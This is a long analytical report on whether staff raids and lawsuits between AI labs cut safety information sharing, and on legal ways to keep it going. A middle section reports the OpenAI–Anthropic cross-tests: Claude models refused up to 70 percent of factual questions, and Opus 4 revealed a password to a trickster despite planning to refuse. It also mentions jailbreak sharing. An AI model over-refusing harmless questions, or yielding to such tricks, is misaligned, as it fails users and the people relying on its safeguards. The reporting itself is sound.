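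| March 2025 | | The Frontier Model Forum announces an information-sharing agreement |
| June 2025 | Meta hires ten OpenAI researchers | Google and OpenAI move away from Scale AI; OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models in early summer |
| August 2025 | xAI sues Xuechen Li | Anthropic cuts off OpenAI's access to Claude; the two labs publish their joint tests |
| September 2025 | xAI sues OpenAI | |
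| February 2026 | Judge Lin first dismisses xAI's suit | The Forum reports that its members have been sharing |
| July 2026 | Apple sues OpenAI | AI company employees sign *Pacing the Frontier* |
| September 2026 | xAI's appeal and Apple's suit continue | Altman, Hassabis and Musk back Amodei's call for a slowdown |

Labs kept announcing joint work after the raids and lawsuits began, which does not suggest that sharing collapsed. But the dates of these announcements can't show what the labs would have shared without the disputes.

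### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, when the Forum wrote that its members "share a desire to get it right on safety". The Forum's *Our mission* describes it as a non-profit that members fund through fees and oversee through a board of their own representatives. Meta and OpenAI were therefore helping to run the same safety body while Zuckerberg was recruiting OpenAI's researchers.

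On 28 March 2025, three months before the raid, the Forum announced that every member had signed an agreement on sharing information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out what it covers:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and tampering with training data;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, and who might be behind them;
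- "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help make biological weapons, attack computer systems or act on its own.

If Lab A found a prompt that got its model to explain how to make a weapon, it could report the prompt as a vulnerability, but sharing under the agreement is voluntary. Only members take part, and the agreement covers only serious risks to public safety and national security. It doesn't cover methods for training better models.

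That narrow scope probably protects the agreement from fights over staff. xAI accused OpenAI of seeking source code and data-centre methods, which Forum members never agreed to exchange. The Forum had also spent a year working with members' experts and lawyers on what to share and how to protect the companies legally. By the time Meta's raid began, it had therefore dealt with some of the legal worries a raid might raise.

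In February 2026, almost eight months after the raid, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had "successfully shared" information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful biological and cyber research.

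This is good evidence that the arrangement survived, but only weak evidence of how much anyone shared. The companies fund and oversee the Forum, so it has little reason to publicise a disappointing year. It also gave no totals and did not say who shared what. If each of the six members had been sending ten reports a year and OpenAI had cut its own to two out of anger at Meta, the total would have fallen from 60 to 52, and the Forum could truthfully have published the same update.

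Still, it is hard to punish one member of a group by withholding a report. If reports go to everyone, OpenAI cannot keep one from Meta without also keeping it from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which took no part in the raid. Those four would then have less reason to send their own findings. Labs that share only in pairs can withhold a report from one rival without affecting what they share with the others.

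The Frontier Model Forum has kept working on related problems, and its *Publications* includes a brief from 23 February 2026 on "adversarial distillation", in which someone trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one against its developer's wishes. Labs have a strong commercial reason to cooperate on this, because a copier blocked by one lab can try the next. The joint brief does not prove that they exchanged details of suspected copiers. If they did, the exchange would be better evidence of a shared interest in protecting their products than of trust.

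Later in 2026, the Frontier Model Forum introduced a common scale for judging how dangerous a jailbreak is when it could help a cyberattacker. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes scores for what the jailbreak lets an attacker do, how wide a range of tasks it works on, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. A common scale makes warnings more useful because the lab receiving them can see which faults to fix first. Sarah Heck of Anthropic thanked "the security experts across member companies who put this together".

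In the announcement, officials from five members praised the scale. Nobody from Meta did, but that is very weak evidence that Meta has left the Forum or stopped contributing.

The Frontier Model Forum does not seem to think the problem is solved. In May 2026, its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* called for "clearer frameworks and protections" to encourage sharing. Legal uncertainty would be a problem even if labs had never hired from one another, but lawsuits over staff probably make the labs' lawyers more cautious.

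### Why is xAI not a member?

xAI does not appear to belong to the Forum. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* names only the six companies that signed the agreement, and the Forum's list of news, which runs into 2026, announces no new member after Amazon and Meta.

Neither xAI nor the Forum seems to have explained publicly why xAI isn't a member. xAI may never have applied, or it might have had trouble meeting the entry requirements, which include published guidelines for assessing risks, safety reviews that can delay a release, support for outside research, and at least three years of funding for the Forum. Musk may also not have wanted to join a body that OpenAI helps run.

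The dispute over Li and the other engineers cannot explain why xAI stayed out of the Forum at first, because it was already outside when it sued. Musk's older quarrel with OpenAI could have played a part, and the lawsuits may have made joining less attractive since, but that is a guess.

xAI does at least use some of the Forum's published work. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) cites the Forum's best practices, including its methods for red-teaming, which means attacking a model deliberately to find its faults. What xAI misses is the confidential exchange. If Anthropic finds a jailbreak that also works on Grok, the members' agreement gives Anthropic no channel for warning xAI, and someone there would have to contact xAI directly.

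The Forum said in February 2026 that it planned to try sharing with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies", but it did not name any. xAI would be an obvious candidate, and we would learn more from its response to an offer than from its absence from the Forum so far.

Musk's company has been willing to do business with at least one Forum member. In May 2026 it made a deal to share computing power from more than 220,000 GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, with Anthropic, according to *xAI*, a page of headlines on the Chinese news site DoNews. In October Musk announced that a product called Grok Bot would use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. He explained that it would use "whatever is most likely to give you the best outcome" (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). By then the company was calling itself SpaceX Super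 Intelligence, as in SpaceXSI's *Introducing the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network* (2026).

These two purchases show that Musk's hostility to OpenAI does not extend to every rival, and that xAI will depend on a competitor when that suits it. But neither purchase requires xAI to admit a weakness in its own models.

### The customers who left Scale AI

Scale AI's customers are the clearest case of labs cutting off the flow of information. They did so within days of Meta's investment in Scale, before most of the departures from OpenAI became public.

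Google was Scale's largest customer and had planned to pay it about $200 million in 2025 for human-labelled training data. On 14 June, Reuters reported, citing five sources, that Google planned to leave Scale and had already talked to Scale's competitors (*Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say*, 2025). Two days later, Fortune (2025) wrote that Microsoft and xAI were also reportedly looking to pull back.

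OpenAI's position was less clear. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, at first indicated that it would keep working with Scale. By 19 June it was phasing the work out, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (2025). But OpenAI had reportedly decided to reduce some of its business with Scale several months before Meta's deal, so the deal may only have finished a cutback that was already happening.

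The customers worried that Meta might learn how its rivals were developing their models. Orders for training data can reveal a good deal about this, even if the finished data doesn't leak. If a lab asks Scale for 20,000 difficult chemistry problems with worked solutions, due in September, anyone who sees the order can guess what the lab thinks its current model does badly and roughly when it hopes to train a better one.

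Meta's investment in Scale was probably enough to drive customers away by itself, since Google would have been paying a company that a rival half owned even if Alexandr Wang had stayed there. Meta's hiring of Wang added to this worry, though it is hard to say by how much. He had run Scale, presumably knew a lot about its customers, and kept a seat on its board after moving to Meta. If Meta had hired him without buying a stake, Google might have relied on Scale's duty of confidentiality and remained a customer.

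A staff move is a plausible contributing cause here, though nobody has documented it as the main one. The loss was also commercial, since Google and OpenAI were buying labelled data through Scale, and there is no sign that they had used Scale to exchange safety warnings.

### OpenAI's access to Claude

Anthropic took a more direct step against a competitor when it withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude through its API, the interface that lets other companies' software use the model. It announced the withdrawal on 1 August 2025, when OpenAI was about to release GPT-5. Anthropic said it acted because OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to test the new model (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*).

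Anthropic blocked OpenAI's access to Claude over an alleged contract breach. Its terms forbid customers to reverse engineer its models or use them to develop competing products, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare the two companies' models at coding, writing and safety. It called such comparisons "industry standard" and Anthropic's decision disappointing.

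Nobody involved seems to have cited staff as a reason for Anthropic cutting OpenAI off. If either lab had a grievance about recruitment, it was more likely OpenAI, because engineers were far more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way. Anthropic cut OpenAI off even though it was gaining from these moves. Competition over coding tools, just before the launch of a rival model, is a much simpler explanation.

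The American Bazaar quotes Anthropic as promising that, despite the decision, OpenAI would keep access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations". That promise may be difficult to apply. A test of how often Claude refuses dangerous requests is a safety evaluation, but it also shows OpenAI whether its own model is more cautious than Claude. Whoever decides which tests count as safety work can therefore widen or narrow OpenAI's access at will.

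### The tests the two labs ran on each other

OpenAI and Anthropic had meanwhile run their own safety tests on each other's models in early summer, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested four of the models then used in ChatGPT. Each lab turned off some external safeguards that would have interfered with the other's tests.

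They published the results on 27 August, 26 days after Anthropic announced the cut-off. OpenAI (2025) reported that the Claude models were very good at keeping a password secret when a user tried to trick them into revealing it, but worse than two of OpenAI's reasoning models at resisting jailbreaks. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of factual test questions, which avoided many errors but made them less useful.

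OpenAI also published some failures in detail. In one, Opus 4 recognised in its reasoning that a user was trying to trick it and planned to refuse, but then revealed a password. Anthropic's tests pointed to weaknesses in OpenAI's models, including a willingness to help with some kinds of misuse. OpenAI accepted that there was room for improvement and said the findings mostly matched its existing research priorities.

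The project gave each company a free, public list of faults in its products, so a lab determined to deny its rival any advantage would not have agreed to it. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Anthropic was still hiring many people from there, but this steady loss of staff evidently did not stop OpenAI from working with it. Former colleagues may even have made the project easier to arrange, though neither lab has said so.

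But the exercise required less trust than it might seem. The labs tested models that were already public, and OpenAI tested Claude through a public API. Neither lab had to explain how it trained its models or why a particular safeguard had failed, the kind of information a lab would be most reluctant to give a company that is hiring its people.

The labs did the testing before the cut-off, so the joint publication shows that they were willing to finish a project during a commercial dispute, but not that they would have started one. OpenAI described the exercise as a pilot and the "first major cross-lab exercise" of its kind, so there was no earlier level of joint testing to compare it with.

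### Secrecy and publication

Labs have probably become more secretive in other ways. DeepMind has tightened its publication rules, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation. Both measures could reduce what outsiders learn about safety.

Fights over staff don't explain much of this. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, more than two years before Meta's raid, it withheld the model's size and training details, citing competition as well as safety. Google also has a competitive reason to withhold methods that could improve ChatGPT or Claude. Even if no researcher ever changed jobs, a lab would not want to publish a technique that gives its product a six-month lead.

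At DeepMind, reduced sharing may be partly a cause of departures, not just a response to them. Some current and former staff told Nolan that the lab's turn from research towards products was among the reasons people left. Researchers often want to publish, so a rule meant to protect know-how can push some of the people who have it towards a competitor.

Outsiders have almost no way to measure a lab's internal restrictions. A lab that restricts access to its code after losing five people has no reason to announce it, and it would probably take much the same steps if it were worried about foreign spies. Disputes over staff are a plausible cause of some of the tighter secrecy, but there is no documented case among these labs in which such a dispute reduced the sharing of safety information.

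### Rivals who called for a slowdown together

The cooperation became more public in 2026. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to ask the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. People working for competitors could still agree on a delicate subject, though the letter isn't evidence that they exchanged technical information.

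Senior people then made similar appeals. In early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for voluntary slowdowns and for shared safety thresholds enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. He said no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer (Mitchell, *OpenAI scientist urges slowdown on AI race amid safety fears*, 2026). Amodei called for a slowdown the same month, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026).

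Musk and Altman were on opposite sides of a lawsuit at the time. xAI was appealing its loss, and OpenAI was seeking its legal fees. Their agreement shows that two executives can fight over staff in court and still support the same safety proposal.

Labs may back a slowdown in public even if they don't trust each other. A lab that expects a rival to break its word has good reason to want a rule that outsiders enforce. If Lab A slows down alone, Lab B can overtake it, but if an auditor holds both to the same limit, Lab A has less need to believe what Lab B tells it. Pachocki's proposal would therefore appeal to labs with very little trust in one another. A lab also gives up much less by backing a slowdown in public than by sending a competitor an account of its own model's failures.

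The labs may also have commercial reasons for these positions. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes the two companies as aligned against open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. Amodei argues that a developer can't withdraw such a model or update its safeguards after releasing it. But OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell access to closed models and would benefit from tighter scrutiny of open ones. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say this could amount to regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors.

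A more practical plan emerged in late September, when The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that the three companies wanted to create their own standards body by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says they based the idea on FINRA, the organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. The labs had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration.

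The new body would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, certifying outside auditors and reporting safety incidents. Common reporting rules could increase sharing more than any of the public appeals, because labs would have less freedom to keep quiet about failures. But the body's enforcement powers have not been settled, and it has not started work.

Google is reportedly building a standards body with Anthropic, even though Anthropic has lately hired more of DeepMind's departing researchers and engineers than Meta or OpenAI has. This suggests that losing staff does not necessarily make a company refuse to cooperate.

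Meta is not among the three companies behind the plan. Its raid on OpenAI might have made it an unwelcome partner, but opposition to a slowdown is a more obvious explanation. Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, describes Zuckerberg as an "AI accelerationist", someone who wants AI to develop faster, and Meta as an obstacle to any attempt to pace the frontier. That disagreement would give Meta reason to stay away even if it got on well with the three companies.

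### No participant has blamed a raid or lawsuit

No executive or researcher at these labs appears to have said publicly that a raid or lawsuit changed what their lab shares about safety. The closest statement is Hassabis's remark that he tries to stay on good terms with other labs' leaders because they may need to cooperate. The remark suggests he thinks bad relations could do harm, but he did not say they had.

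The lack of such statements is weak evidence, because a lab that withheld a warning out of spite would be unlikely to say so. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 percent chance that some lab has cut back its sharing because of a fight over staff, and a 90 percent chance that such a lab would keep it secret. After hearing nothing, the outsider should lower the 50 percent estimate only to about 47 percent.

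The public record is also distorted. Companies announce when they start working together but seldom when they stop, which probably makes cooperation look healthier than it is. But reporters are more interested in a quarrel between two famous companies than in a jailbreak report that reaches the right person on time. Calls between friends at different labs leave no public trace, and the engineers von Hippel studied did much of their sharing that way.

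Lawsuits occasionally make private exchanges public. The emails OpenAI published in August 2026 show its communication with Apple breaking down, but the two companies were arguing about files a former employee might have kept, not trying to warn each other about a dangerous model.

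## What can labs lawfully do to limit the damage?

US antitrust law forbids the simplest way to end talent raids, which would be for the labs to agree not to recruit from one another. The Justice Department sued Apple and Google over such agreements in 2010.

### The agreements between Apple, Google and others

In February 2005, Google was trying to hire engineers from the team behind Apple's web browser. Steve Jobs, who ran Apple, called Google co-founder Sergey Brin. Brin told colleagues by email that Jobs had said, "if you hire a single one of these people that means war".

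The Justice Department alleged that by 2006 at the latest, executives at Apple and Google had agreed not to "cold call" each other's employees, meaning recruiters wouldn't approach people who hadn't applied. Each company put the other on an internal do-not-call list. Apple had similar agreements with Adobe and Pixar, and Google had one with Intel. Google also promised not to cold call Intuit's employees.

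Senior executives managed these agreements themselves. In March 2007, Jobs complained to Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive and a member of Apple's board, that a Google recruiter had contacted an Apple engineer. Google's staffing director promised to fire the recruiter within the hour, and Jobs forwarded the news to Apple's head of human resources, adding only a smiley face. On another occasion, Schmidt preferred that a colleague explain the policy verbally, to avoid a paper trail "over which we can be sued later", although Pixar's executives told their staff to keep a paper trail.

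The government sued all six companies on 24 September 2010 and announced a settlement the same day. According to Mondaq, the government alleged in its complaint that the agreements were illegal "per se" under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute. A court condemns a per se violation without asking whether it did any good in the particular case. The settlement, a court-enforceable consent decree, barred the companies for five years from any anticompetitive agreement that stopped anyone from recruiting staff, by cold call or otherwise.

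The truce did not keep Apple and Google on good terms either. Six months before the government sued, Apple sued HTC, which made phones that ran Google's Android software.

### Who pays for a truce

A no-poach agreement mainly hurts employees, who may never learn what they could earn elsewhere. In the earlier example, Meta's $10 million offer could have led OpenAI to raise a researcher's pay from $2 million to $5 million. Under a no-poach agreement, Meta would not make the offer and OpenAI would have no reason to give the raise, so the researcher would lose at least $3 million a year.

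A class action over the agreements of the 2000s covered about 64,000 engineers and other staff. The plaintiffs' expert estimated their lost pay at more than $3 billion. Judge Lucy Koh rejected a $324.5 million settlement as too low in 2014, then approved a $415 million settlement with Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel in 2015. That was about $6,500 a person before legal fees, and at most 14 percent of the expert's estimate. The plaintiffs had commissioned the estimate, but if the true loss was even half that much, the companies saved more than they paid.

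### Do the federal guidelines still stand?

*Antitrust and Worker Welfare* (Hovenkamp, 2026) traces antitrust law's protection of workers to 1926, when the Supreme Court condemned an agreement among shipowners to limit seamen's wages. Morgan Lewis (2025) reports that in 2016 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned that they would treat "naked" no-poach agreements, those that serve no legitimate joint project, as crimes.

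The two agencies replaced that guidance on 16 January 2025, days before the Trump administration took office. The FTC approved the new guidelines by three votes to two, as Kozol reports in *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Guidelines for Business Activities Affecting Workers*. Andrew Ferguson, who voted against them, now chairs the commission.

The agencies had not formally withdrawn the guidelines by 22 January 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, which advises companies to watch what the agencies do instead of relying on the text. Ferguson has set up a task force whose priorities include no-poach agreements. In April 2025 the Justice Department won its first jury conviction in a criminal labour-market case, and a home-health executive got 40 months in prison, partly for conspiring to hold down nurses' pay. Federal prosecutors have had less success with no-poach cases, but a lab's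 lawyers would be unlikely to approve an agreement just because prosecutors often lose.

A secret truce would also be fragile, because any lab in it could escape punishment by reporting the others. In Britain, where DeepMind is based, the competition authority fined several sports broadcasters in 2025 for colluding on freelancers' pay, but it did not fine Sky, which had reported the arrangement. Among the AI labs, xAI would readily report OpenAI.

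Labs also cannot safely share information about pay. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the 2025 guidelines warn against exchanging sensitive employment data, even through a third party. OpenAI would therefore run a legal risk by asking Meta whether it was really offering $100 million.

A narrower promise might be lawful. The Justice Department objected in 2010 that the agreements had no limits of time, place, job or product, so they were broader than any collaboration between the companies could justify. For example, two labs that spend three months testing each other's unreleased models might promise not to recruit the dozen people involved until six months after the project ends. This promise would address the fear that a safety exchange shows a rival whom to hire.

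Such a clause would still carry some risk, especially in California, where the attorney general obtained $500,000 from a cleaning company in December 2025 over its no-poach agreements with customers. No AI lab is known to have tried one.

### Paying people to stay

Retention pay is clearly legal, and labs use it heavily, as OpenAI did with its August 2025 awards. Its main drawback is that a lab can't tell who would otherwise leave. If five people on a team of 100 are about to leave and the lab gives everyone $4 million, it spends $400 million to keep five, or $80 million each. Paying only those with an outside offer costs much less, but it gives everyone a reason to get one.

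Slow vesting makes a raid more expensive but does not prevent it. It may also keep people who no longer want to be there, which does not help a research team much.

### Garden leave at Google DeepMind

In Britain, employers can also use non-competes to delay a researcher's move to a rival. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepMind was enforcing non-competes of six to twelve months on some AI researchers. Engineers working on projects such as Gemini often face six months and senior researchers up to a year, according to TechSpot's *Google's DeepMind accused of paying AI staff to do nothing*. Some spend this period on garden leave, with full pay.

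At the pace of progress Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found, many of the training tricks a researcher remembers would become obsolete during a year's leave. The leave would cost a year's salary, and the work the researcher would have done in that time would be lost.

Non-competes also hurt researchers, even those on full pay. "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?" one former DeepMind employee asked. A rival may be unwilling to hold a job open that long, and a researcher's general skills become outdated along with the secrets. Google says it uses non-competes selectively and that its contracts match market standards.

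DeepMind's hires per departure fell to about two despite these restrictions. It might have lost even more people without them, but they evidently don't make people want to stay, and they may deter recruits who see them in the contract.

DeepMind may not be able to use non-competes for much longer. On 9 October 2026 the British government promised legislation on them, though *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses* (Crane, 2026) notes that it gave no details. The Budget later that month added little, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*. A month before the government made that promise, Inherent Labs, a start-up founded by former DeepMind staff, published a letter from 20 founders calling for an end to non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave, as Syzov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian site InternetUA.

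In *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, Ward-Brennan (2026) expects firms to respond to a ban by using more garden leave. Employees would at least still have an income. But the prime minister, Andy Burnham, also wants to restrict long notice periods, and garden leave is usually a notice period spent at home.

In California, a lab can offer an employee paid leave, as xAI did with Jimmy Fraiture, but it probably can't require the employee to stay on leave for long, given the state's strict limits on non-competes.

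### Certificates on the way out and in

Certifications are easy to require, but they do little to stop a person who is willing to lie. Both sides of the xAI case used them. xAI had Xuechen Li certify that he had returned its documents, and OpenAI makes recruits agree not to bring any in.

Checking the logs before the employee signs would help more. xAI discovered the alleged copying ten days after Li's last day. If it had reviewed his transfers during his final week, it could have asked about them in his exit interview, while he still worked there.

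An employer also has to make the promise possible to keep. An honest person could sign a certificate and be in breach of it days later if company information keeps arriving on their own devices. OpenAI says this sometimes happened to people who had left xAI and tried to leave its work chats.

Exit terms can do harm when they go beyond protecting secrets. DeepMind staff have objected to a lifelong ban on disparaging the company because they fear it could silence warnings about AI risks, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Google says it will ease the terms for new hires. A former employee who can't safely criticise their old lab may also hesitate to tell new colleagues that one of the old lab's safeguards doesn't work.

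### Writing before suing

A lab that finds its files were copied can tell the new employer before it sues. According to OpenAI's answer to xAI's complaint, OpenAI's lawyers repeatedly asked xAI's lawyers for specific information about what was missing, so that they could check whether any of it was at OpenAI and "mitigate the situation if it ever was". OpenAI says xAI didn't respond and then sued without warning. Whether or not that account is accurate, xAI had 44 days to write to OpenAI between discovering the alleged copying and suing.

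A useful letter would name the employee, the dates and the files, and ask the new employer to search its systems for those files. The old lab can avoid disclosing what the files contain by sending a hash of each one, which is a short code computed from the contents. The new employer can then look for files with the same hash. Renaming a file doesn't change its hash, but editing it does, so this search can find only exact copies of files, not know-how.

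A letter to the new employer could give a dishonest recruit time to delete the evidence. But once a company expects a lawsuit, it has a duty to preserve relevant evidence, and deletion after a letter looks terrible in court. The new employer also can't plead ignorance after receiving the letter, which gives an innocent lab a strong incentive to investigate and makes a guilty one easier to sue.

Labs have done a poor job of raising concerns with each other before going to court. Apple's letter to OpenAI in February 2026 came to nothing after a misdirected email, and OpenAI later went to court over its own former employee without first telling Apple. No standing agreement between labs is known to exist, though one that named a contact at each lab and allowed two weeks for a reply would cost almost nothing.

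### What antitrust law lets labs tell each other

Safety exchanges raise a different antitrust problem. Courts usually judge an exchange of information by weighing its benefits against its harm to competition, so a warning about a dangerous prompt should be fairly safe. An offer to delay a model if a competitor delays its own is much riskier. According to Lawfare, a coordinated pause would be illegal per se, however good the reason, if a court saw it as a restriction of output.

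Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause and notify the other developers, who would pause work on similar models until someone had dealt with the danger. According to Lawfare's analysis, the legal risk of such a pause depends on how firmly the labs must commit to it.

Even discussing a slowdown can lead to a lawsuit. In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built the complaint from public statements, including Amodei's that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (AP, 2026) adds that the plaintiffs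 claim harm to paying subscribers. Public support for the same idea is weak evidence of an agreement, but company lawyers who read the complaint will become more careful.

In-house lawyers were already cautious about contact between labs. According to Just Security, they don't let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security because the law is too unclear, and lab employees privately call this a central reason for the lack of collaboration. The labs want an exemption, so they have a motive to exaggerate the problem, but the complaint is plausible because lawyers rarely get blamed for blocking a harmless call.

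The International Center for Law & Economics cites an argument that antitrust worries may have kept unreleased models out of projects like the joint tests by OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither lab appears to have given that reason, and ordinary commercial secrecy would also explain why those models were left out.

Some of the uncertainty comes from the government. In December 2024 the FTC voted three to two to withdraw the 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and told companies to consult the statutes and court decisions instead. The FTC and the Justice Department opened an inquiry into replacement guidance on 23 February 2026, according to Arnold & Porter (2026). In their announcement, officials from the two agencies (2026) complained that the "abrupt withdrawal" had left companies without guidance. The agencies were still working on the replacement in July, according to the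 U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

### A narrow safe harbour or a broad exemption?

People have proposed two kinds of protection. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies for safe harbours, which are rules that treat conduct within set limits as lawful, to cover joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity. In July 2026, senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill on how antitrust law applies to sharing information about the risks of frontier models. Congress does not appear to have passed it.

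AI companies have also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Their suspicion is reasonable, since companies allowed to decide together when to release products can also protect their prices.

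That objection is much weaker against a rule limited to jailbreaks and security flaws. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves more room for safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *AI & Antitrust*, was still asking experts whether labs needed an exemption, clearer guidance or nothing new.

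The narrow rule would be more useful to a lab that has just lost staff to a rival. The lab's leaders would lose a respectable excuse for silence and would have to decide whether they wanted to withhold a warning.

### A go-between, and categories agreed in advance

If Lab A finds the dangerous prompt while it is still furious with Lab B over the raid, it could send the prompt to a neutral intermediary, which would test it on every lab's models and tell each lab only its own results. Lab B would learn that its model had a fault to fix, but not who found the prompt, whose model failed first, or which team it might try to recruit.

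The intermediary would need access to the models and would hold a collection of working attacks, which would make it a target for thieves. With only half a dozen labs, Lab B might also guess the source. Nor would using an intermediary make an illegal exchange legal. If it passed on release dates, the labs would face much the same legal risk as if they had told each other directly.

The Frontier Model Forum does part of this job, though a body run by its members is not fully neutral. The list of categories that its members agreed on before the raids began is more useful here. In the earlier example, requiring four approvals stopped about a third of warnings. If the lawyers and executives approve a whole category in advance, and only one person has to approve each warning, a tenth are stopped. To block a warning, an angry executive would then have to interrupt a routine process rather than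 just decline to start one.

Labs have used this approach for at least one narrow problem. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models. Sharing this information requires little trust, because it describes an outsider's behaviour rather than a weakness in the sender's own safeguards.

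Larger groups can create their own problems. In Project Glasswing, 40 large companies share technical data and get access to an advanced model to secure their systems. ProMarket warns that this could look like a collective refusal to deal with everyone left out. A safety exchange that any qualified lab can join would be easier to defend.

### Assessors inside the labs

A lab can use an outside assessor to prove something to its rivals without showing them the evidence. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations publish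 independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays.

METR works inside two competing labs. If it finds that a monitoring method fails at one, it will know what to look for at the other, though confidentiality presumably prevents it from telling the second lab why. This arrangement requires both labs to trust METR's staff, but not each other. Those staff will acquire some of the most valuable know-how in the industry, and any lab could try to hire them.

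Commercial rivalry still limits what assessors can publish. In November, METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so rivals could not check METR's published conclusion.

### Reports that the law requires

A legal duty to report depends even less on goodwill between labs. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Because the duty comes from the state rather than from an agreement between labs, it raises few antitrust worries.

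SB 53 would do little for Lab B, however. The reports go to the state, which must publish anonymised summaries once a year, starting in 2027. By then a dangerous prompt could have been circulating for months. The law also defines an incident narrowly, mostly as actual harm, stolen model files or loss of control, so a jailbreak that Lab A found in its own tests would probably not count. And it applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that capable models may fall below as training methods improve.

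A federal testing requirement could cover more, but its effect would depend on its design and staffing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal for a government centre to evaluate models before release. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline, so an understaffed centre would hardly constrain developers. The institute also suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier labs to assess.
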